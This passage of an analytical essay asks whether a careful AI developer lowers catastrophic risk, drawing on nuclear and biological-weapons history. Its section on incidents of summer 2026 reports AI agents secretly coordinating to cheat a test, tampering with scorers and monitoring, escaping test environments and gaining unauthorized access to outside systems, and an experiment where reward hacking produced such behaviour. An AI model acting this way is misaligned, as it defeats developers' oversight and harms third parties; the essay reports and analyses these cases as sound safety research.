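Tegmark doubts that these choices can achieve enough. He argues that most alignment work on language models trains them not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He compares it to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also points out that regulators demand numbers for much less dangerous machines, such as a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour for jet engines. No developer can offer such a figure for AGI, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for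 controlling it. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he wouldn't believe it, because a company that feared losing the race would want its rivals to be able to control their systems.

A reader called Noosphere89 took up the challenge, proposing to train a system on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values before it became capable enough to fool the people evaluating it. Tegmark replied that this came with no proofs or even numerical limits on the risk. Noosphere89 had also argued that many approaches to alignment can fail without much harm, provided that a few succeed. That is true of research, where people can discard the failures, but less true of a finished system, because its developers have to pick an approach and may not find out that it failed until too late.

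Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, and it helps to take it apart. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide it into four claims that must all be true:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. The resulting systems won't be aligned with human survival.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight.
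4. The first such failure would be final, with no usable warning beforehand.

According to Lawfare's review, the book focuses mostly on what follows if engineers succeed in building superintelligence, rather than on whether they can. A builder's character doesn't affect whether current techniques can produce superintelligence or how powerful it would be. But character could matter for alignment if a careful developer can get better results from the same techniques, and for warning signs if a careful developer would notice them and stop.

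Barrett and colleagues find that the argument can be assessed but is hard to settle. AI capability has so far grown with computing power and data, but they leave open whether that will continue up to superintelligence. Much of the evidence is theory and analogy, because the system doesn't exist. If each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. That is well short of certainty that everyone dies, but far more risk than any regulator would accept from a jet engine.

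They also note two limits of the argument. It assumes that developers will keep using current training methods, so it would not apply to a builder with a better method. It also does not cover catastrophes that don't need superintelligence, such as those that people cause on purpose with weaker systems, and the builder's identity matters most for these.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest recent case of AI systems acting against their developer's wishes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the six days they spent at OpenAI trying to understand what its agents had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) summarizes the findings. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board while trying to do well on an internal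 test. After finding the answers, they tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company. Good intentions also failed to prevent incidents at Anthropic, which reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during testing. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, and human error contributed to them. In the three cases Anthropic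 disclosed, an outside company's test environment mistakenly had internet access, although the models had been told it didn't.

Anthropic partly blamed the test environment, but its preliminary analysis also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning: when the models saw evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm to finish a narrow task.

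Two companies, one founded largely out of concern about AI's risks, had the same kind of failure within weeks of each other. Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say they would expect this. Cotra's warning to Axios also fits their view. She called relying on more secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for holes.

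But the details also partly support Amodei. OpenAI has said that its staff saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the attack. A developer that stopped to find out why might have prevented the attack. And none of these systems was superintelligent, so the incidents can't show whether a careful developer could control a superintelligent one.

### Good intentions and competence

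An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence about what a builder can change. Models learn partly by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success, and some tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic suspected that such flaws had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real tasks where models had cheated or could have, then put it into simulations that drew on the incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated companies, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better.

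The same company, with the same intentions, made all of these models. The quality of the training tasks made the difference, and finding the flawed ones takes skill and time. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent. Even so, some flawed tasks got through, in some cases because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings. A company in more of a hurry, or with fewer good engineers, would presumably have missed more of them. (Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and had an obvious interest in finding that its precautions worked.)

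Good intentions seem to reduce the risk of losing control mainly by making a builder willing to take the time to become competent, but they don't provide the competence. A kind but sloppy company might lose control of a system it built to cure diseases. A ruthless government with excellent engineers might keep firm control of its AI and use it to oppress people. It also has a selfish reason to avoid losing control, because it would lose its power along with everyone else.

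Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has the necessary competence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. The operators caused a catastrophe by neglecting safety manuals, but people understood the theory of the reactor well. AI researchers have no such theory or manuals. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that it doesn't matter whether the good guys or the bad guys build the AI: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

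Anthropic's experiment counts against a sweeping version of this, since researchers can already identify and reduce some causes of bad behaviour, but it doesn't refute the version about superintelligence. If a powerful misaligned system would hide its misalignment until nobody could stop it, which is part of the fourth claim on Barrett and colleagues' list, then good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about such a system, because developers could fix every fault they found and miss those the system concealed.

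### An example with invented numbers

Suppose either a careful or a careless builder will develop an AI system. The table gives each builder's chance of causing a catastrophe in the four ways that don't involve losing control. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity at most one of the four catastrophes can happen.

| Source of catastrophe | Careful builder | Careless builder |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's own misuse | 1% | 8% |
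| Misuse by customers | 1% | 8% |
| Theft and copying | 4% | 5% |
| Pressure on rivals | 4% | 4% |
| Total if nobody loses control | 10% | 25% |

The careless builder is also malicious, so it is much more likely to misuse its own system. The two builders differ greatly in the risk of misuse, slightly in the risk of theft, and not at all in the pressure they put on rivals.

The total in the table doesn't include the risk of losing control. The other dangers add to the overall risk only if the builder keeps control, because otherwise the catastrophe has already happened. If *L* is the chance of losing control and *R* is the total from the table, the overall risk is *L* + (1 − *L*) × *R*. If *L* is 50 per cent, for example, the careful builder's risk is 50 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or 55 per cent.

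| Chance of losing control | Careful builder's total | Careless builder's total | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for both | 11.8% | 26.5% | 14.7 |
| 50% for both | 55% | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| 90% for both | 91% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
| 30% for careful, 90% for careless | 37% | 92.5% | 55.5 |

When loss of control is unlikely, the careless builder is more than twice as dangerous as the careful one. The gap shrinks as loss of control becomes more likely for both, and at 90 per cent the careful builder's advantage is only 1.5 points. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk from superintelligence is at least that high. If they are right, the world gains almost nothing when the careful builder wins.

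The last row assumes Amodei is right that care makes a large difference to control. The gap is then wider than in any other row, even though loss of control is still the largest danger for both builders. The argument that identity hardly matters therefore holds only if the risk of losing control is both high and about equal for everyone.

But the careful builder's total risk in that row is still 37 per cent, more than three times its total in the first row. It is low only compared with the careless builder's 92.5 per cent, and that comparison assumes that only one of them builds a system. If both do, the world faces both risks, unless the careful builder's system can prevent a catastrophe from the careless builder's.

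Even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, a builder's intentions would also matter because a well-intentioned builder could decide to stop, as Amodei says Anthropic would if safety proved impossible. But the company would have to recognize in time that its precautions were no longer working, and it would have little reason to think so if the system concealed its misalignment.

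## The atomic and hydrogen bombs as a test

Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, lost their original reason for building while the work was under way. They had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that the only scientist who then left the project on moral grounds was the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat.

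### The fear of a German bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Within five months the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, rather than many tons. They argued in a memorandum, quoted in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. They thought Britain should start making one quickly, even if it never meant to attack with it.

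Rotblat reasoned the same way. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed the bomb only to deter a German one. He never imagined that they should use it, even against Germany.

This aim was more modest than the entente strategy's. A country that only wants to deter a German bomb doesn't have to stay ahead, or even finish first, provided that Germany can't win the war in the meantime. And it has no reason to continue once Germany has stopped.

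Ord considers the fear reasonable. Germany committed politically to nuclear research early, and it had the industrial means, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But the Nazis had driven out many of the people they needed. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 emigrated, and exiles helped the Allied programmes excel.

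In 1942 Germany decided against a serious effort to build an atomic bomb, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its project as in the three before, so most of its spending came after the rival it feared had dropped out. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in the bomb, said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing".

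People who build a weapon because of a rival need to keep checking what the rival is doing. The Allies sent agents ahead of their troops to investigate the German programme, but only very late in the war. Anyone who builds AI because they think China is racing to AGI has the same need, and the evidence for such a race is mixed.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

*Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory, but the purpose Groves described didn't depend on Germany.

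When Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to return to Britain. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's main weapons laboratory, produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The secrecy made his departure much less likely to persuade anyone else.

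In conversations before and after he left, Rotblat heard several reasons why others had stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought they should debate its use only after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

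This is one man's account, forty years later, of colleagues he disagreed with. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but none of these reasons for staying involves Germany. A company that promises to stop if building AI proves too dangerous will have to rely on people who are just as curious and worried about their careers.

Rotblat didn't think he was immune either. He wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

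### What the scientists asked for instead

Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, concluded that the United States should drop it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later a group at the project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They warned that a surprise attack would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race" and might destroy the chance of an international agreement, and they wanted a demonstration first. They also forecast that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017), and the Soviet Union had one four years later.

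In July the chemist Farrington Daniels arranged a secret poll at the Chicago laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding two divisions.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
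| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the scientists wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the weapon. But the most popular option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a real target. Only 13 per cent chose an option that ruled out military use. Most wanted the government to limit how it used the weapon, but few wanted it to give the weapon up.

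Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues made a similar case in *A Petition to the President of the United States*. The physicist Leo Szilard had done more than anyone to interest the American government in the bomb. He argued that the danger of an atomic attack on America, which had justified the work, had passed with Germany's defeat. The signers wanted Japan to know the terms of surrender and have a chance to accept them before any attack, and the president to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord recounts that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed the petition and that it never reached President Truman. Its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signers.

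This history weakens the hope that well-meaning people can build a dangerous technology and then steer its use from inside. The scientists had the most leverage while the government still needed them to make the bomb work. But in 1941 Roosevelt had already reserved policy questions for a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not even to discuss them. By the time Szilard's petition went out, the scientists had tested a bomb and the army had the weapon. Anthropic is better placed because it owns its models and can withhold them, though the government has already shown it can order the company to cut off some of its users.

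### Bargaining from a monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The entente strategy depends on democracies being able to turn such a lead into a good agreement.

The physicist Niels Bohr had suggested telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and bringing them in as partners to avert an arms race. Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill rejected it. In 1946 the American government proposed the bolder Baruch Plan at the United Nations, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. An international body would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Baruch also insisted on punishments that no great power could veto.

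In the Soviet view, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* (2026), the plan required intrusive inspections in return for only a promise that America would eventually give up its bombs. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them treat the plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

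A supporter of the entente strategy could reply that the American lead was too small. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A lead in superintelligence might be worth far more. But American officials had hoped the bomb would make Stalin more willing to compromise, and according to Holloway it made him more stubborn, because he feared looking weak. China's leaders could react the same way to an American lead in AI.

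Spies helped shorten the American monopoly. Soviet agents had a summary of Britain's atomic research by September 1941 and very detailed information on the plutonium bomb by October 1945. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. People who had set out to defend democracy had helped Stalin get the bomb, most of them without knowing it.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

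The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 started a secret argument in Washington over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and other physicists wanted a crash programme to build one. This case is a clearer test of restraint than the Manhattan Project because the rival was real, the two countries were not at war, and scientists could advise against the weapon before anyone knew how to make it.

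Atomic bombs get their energy from splitting heavy atoms. In the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, the heat from an atomic bomb would start a fusion reaction in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, explained that deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so once this worked, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

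All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, though in the same report they called for more atomic weapons for the battlefield. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the Super, whatever the Soviets did. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians, and that because its power had no inherent limit, it "might become a weapon of genocide". They doubted that an American Super would deter a Soviet one, and thought America could answer an attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. By holding back, they thought, America might also set an example that limited "the totality of war".

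Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more flexible. The United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if necessary.

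Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. Bundy (1982), in The New York Review of Books, recounts that the final meeting with his three main advisers lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. Everyone nodded, and he said "we have no choice". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him by arguing that it would be intolerable if only the Soviets had the weapon, and that American restraint wouldn't stop others from developing it.

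York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, gives the main tests that followed.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | First true hydrogen bomb | 10 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Bomb with some energy from fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb that aircraft could readily carry | 15 megatons |
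| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

### Whether America could have held back

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He assumed America would have kept improving its atomic bombs, continued theoretical work, and started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953.

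In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the Americans would have had one between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would hardly have mattered, because turning a successful test into a useful stockpile takes years. America would also have had many atomic bombs, including one of 500 kilotons, far more powerful than the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

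York thought it more likely that the Soviets wouldn't have tested their hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958. The American test of 1952 showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. The American program therefore probably sped up the Soviet progress that was used to justify it.

He thought there was much less than an even chance that restraint would have led both countries to forgo the weapon. But he argued that the attempt would have been worthwhile anyway, because America could have failed without losing its security. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner who had pushed for the Super, thought the Soviets would never have given America time to catch up. Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called that "almost surely nonsense".

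But Bundy also thinks York's argument fails politically, since any president who had held back alone would have suffered terribly when the Soviets tested the weapon. There is little sign that the Soviets would have held back too. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, couldn't see why Stalin would follow an American example, and Bundy agrees that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave a solid reason. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness, and would have pressed on either way. If Sakharov was right, this wasn't a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back if they could trust each other to do the same.

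Bundy thinks Truman was right to build the hydrogen bomb if the only alternative was to abstain alone, but he objects that nobody offered the president a third choice. With a little more work, Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a ban on large thermonuclear tests. It would have required no inspectors on Soviet soil, and both sides could have continued with theory. The time to try was before the first test. Vannevar Bush saw this and argued for a delay in 1952, but by then the programme had too much momentum.

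Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted a test ban, and Bundy doesn't claim that he would. The Joint Chiefs were probably right that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb regardless. But that didn't mean America had to hurry, because York's reconstruction suggests that it could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up.

### What the bomb did to American democracy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for people who shared it intending to harm the United States.

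Secrecy kept information from officials as well as voters. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, helped advise on the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman made his decision before a public debate could begin, as he had wanted, and Bundy found no audible complaint afterwards about how Truman had made it. Bundy thinks secrecy also damaged the decision itself, because Fermi and Rabi kept quiet as instructed and no one asked them to develop their idea.

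The power to use the bomb went to the president alone. In November 1950 Truman gave the impression that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use it in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance that the decision would remain with the president. Keeping that decision from the generals upheld civilian control of the military, and so democratic values. But it also let one elected official begin a nuclear war without asking Congress, and once the United States and the Soviet Union both had long-range missiles, the president might have only minutes to consult anyone.

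Dissent became risky too. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that at a 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, a lawyer confronted him with his statement that "a super bomb should never be produced". Oppenheimer lost his clearance. The chairman of the hearing board dismissed the charge about the hydrogen bomb as irrelevant, but he insisted that advisers must genuinely believe that America needed the strongest possible offensive forces, a test that Bundy points out President Eisenhower would have failed.

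In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell had feared something much worse: a world in which permanent danger of war made "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society, and rulers organized work, industry and public opinion around fighting. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that America avoided this during the Cold War because Americans distrusted a strong central government and had institutions through which they could resist it. Their resistance kept down taxes and conscription, and left most weapons production to private companies. The Soviet Union lacked such resistance and came much closer to Lasswell's picture.

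The bomb may even have helped. America's defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, and Eisenhower thought government spending had begun to damage the economy. He therefore relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large conventional forces. A country that defends itself this way needs fewer conscripts and less tax revenue.

Voters also kept some influence over nuclear weapons. Holloway suggests that the peace movement and public opinion may have led politicians to treat the bomb as different from other weapons, and Eisenhower complained that this "tabu" made it harder to use. Friedberg's case is strong for American society as a whole, but weaker for nuclear decisions, which a handful of people made in secret. The institutions he describes also faced less of a threat from the hydrogen bomb than they may face from AI, because a government can't use a bomb to read its citizens'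 messages or replace striking workers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hatz argues that nuclear history can help people thinking about AI even where the two technologies differ, by showing them which policies not to copy. Ord draws one such lesson from Soviet spying. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, leaving the leader almost no time for safety.

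The largest difference is that a bomb doesn't pursue goals of its own. The Manhattan Project's nearest equivalent to loss of control was Teller's worry, raised in 1942, that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole world. A German test would have carried the same risk as an American one, so the builder's values would have made no difference. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

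Compton held that beating a dictatorship to a weapon didn't justify every risk, even during a war against one. But he and his colleagues could check the danger with calculations, which soon convinced them that the reaction was impossible. Ord notes that no outsider reviewed those calculations, and that the people who made them wanted the bomb. He also points to the American test of March 1954, which was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. AI developers can't yet make even an imperfect calculation of this kind for a superintelligent system.

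The bomb was also a government project. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb applied to the whole country, and no American company could have built one without him. An AI company that stops leaves its American competitors free to continue. But it can end its own project and tell everyone why, and Rotblat could do neither when he left the bomb project.

Giving up the Super would have cost America nothing except a weapon. The General Advisory Committee knew of no peaceful use for it. AI has many, so restraint can delay medicines and other benefits, and a ban has to distinguish dangerous systems from useful ones. (Nuclear technology as a whole is closer to AI in this respect, because reactors produce electricity and can also produce plutonium for bombs.)

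AI agreements would also be harder to check. Fermi and Rabi could count on detecting a hydrogen bomb test from another continent, but developers can train and test a model inside a building. Many of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, much as governments control uranium. But chips don't give off radiation, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. Baker, one of the more optimistic researchers in the review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

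York's argument for waiting is the hardest to apply to AI. It depended on a large stock of atomic bombs that could deter the Soviets while America caught up, and on the years any country would need to turn one successful test into an arsenal. A developer can run many copies of a new AI model almost at once, and the model may help design its successor. If this speeds up development greatly, a country that waits until its rival builds superintelligence may have no time to catch up. If the effect is weak, and older AI systems and nuclear weapons still deter attack, the country could wait with much less risk.

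## Biological weapons and gene research as a test

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and do only defensive research, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nearly twenty years earlier, Truman had decided that he had no choice about the hydrogen bomb. The army had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and its secret trials suggested that they would work.

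### Why Nixon stopped

Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An epidemic could spread widely whoever started it, so this reason applied to American weapons as much as to Soviet ones. Nixon put weaker limits on chemical weapons, which are easier to confine to a battlefield, promising only that America wouldn't use them first.

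Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had a more strategic argument. America already had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its power. But they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons, and by perfecting them, America would show poorer countries how to threaten it. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson wrote that America's leading role gave it an important and possibly decisive influence on whether others held back. He thought others would be more likely to build biological weapons if America did, whereas people who build a dangerous technology often say that others would build it anyway.

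Some months later Nixon also ended military research on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson for that decision.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a less flattering account. American planners feared that hostile countries would adopt germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By giving them up, Nixon could suggest that they had little military use, although the secret trials had shown the opposite. He also needed good publicity because he was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. If this is right, the renunciation worked partly by hiding how effective the weapons were. AI companies tend to publicize what their systems can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview even while withholding it.

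Nixon also endorsed a British draft treaty that, by his account, only Canada had supported until then. It became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Whether work with an agent is allowed depends largely on its purpose, because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines against them.

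The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Nixon administration accepted this because it thought it was giving up weapons it didn't need.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. The following year its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. Together with the army's laboratories, it grew into the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to use new genetic engineering methods to make such diseases harder to treat.

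In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson found this plausible for years, but in 1992 he led a team to the city that showed most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from people who left it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

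Nixon's example didn't persuade the Soviets to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to America in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by passing false information through double agents, even though the government was keeping Nixon's promise.

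The CIA didn't fully keep the promise either. Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, an opinion column, says the agency kept a secret cache of biological agents and toxins, and blames Nixon for leaving the Defense Department to carry out his order without effective White House control. A Senate committee made the cache public in 1975. The column treats the two countries' cheating as comparable, which is hard to accept because the American cache was small and broke a president's order, while the other country had an industry. Still, the cache suggests that a leader who announces restraint needs a way to check his own officials as well as his rivals.

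Inspections of American laboratories might have reassured Soviet leaders who wrongly thought that America was cheating. But those leaders also had other motives. Soviet biologists who wanted money and modern equipment had told them that the new genetics could produce powerful weapons, and that argument didn't depend on what the Americans were doing.

Inspectors would at least have made the cheating harder. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts hid a great deal and lied about much of the rest, but the visitors still left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. They also had Pasechnik's account to tell them what to look for. The Soviet case is therefore decent evidence that a government can cheat on an unverified promise for almost two decades. It is weaker evidence that verification would have stopped it, because vaccines and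 weapons need much of the same equipment. (Anyone who wants to check an agreement on AI has a similar problem.)

The convention binds 189 countries but still has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections until the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any measures to strengthen the convention must now also cover risks from AI.

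### Whether America was worse off

America could still defend itself if it was wrong about the Soviets, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons and it kept working on vaccines and protective equipment. American germ weapons would have added another way to retaliate, but they wouldn't have helped treat victims. They would also have required a second set of plants from which a pathogen could escape, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk.

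Stopping had disadvantages. With a large programme of their own, American scientists might have noticed sooner what their Soviet counterparts were doing, and the United States was badly prepared for some of the diseases the Soviets were working on. Nobody knows how much this would have mattered in a war, since there wasn't one. Still, it is hard to name anything that happened between 1969 and the Soviet collapse that American biological weapons would have prevented.

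York's case for waiting on the hydrogen bomb also relied on weapons America already had. If Aschenbrenner is right that a superintelligent system could defeat a nuclear deterrent, Nixon was much better protected than an AI developer would be against a rival with such a system.

The renunciation also did some good despite the Soviet programme, because governments that want biological weapons now have to deny it. The Soviets hid their programme from their own citizens and most of their diplomats, and South Africa's apartheid government, which had a programme in the 1980s, was just as secretive. Secrecy makes a programme harder to find, but also harder to recruit for, brag about or use as a threat.

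### The anthrax letters

Nixon's order limited American research to defence but left some room for interpretation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) allowed scientists to study the offensive side of biological agents as far as planning defences required. Researchers working on defence had to keep some of the germs an attacker might use, and the army's institute for this work was at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the weapons programme.

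In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. That October the National Security Archive (2001) published declassified records of Nixon's decision and described biological warfare as a threat that had just become real.

The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Fort Detrick institute. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who looked after the flask and had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades, had sent the letters alone. It suggested, as one motive, that his vaccine programme was in trouble and he hoped an attack would revive interest in it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

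The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review its laboratory work. In 2011 their committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but didn't prove it, and that the government had overstated the strength of the link. The scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The committee didn't judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone, and pointed to other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

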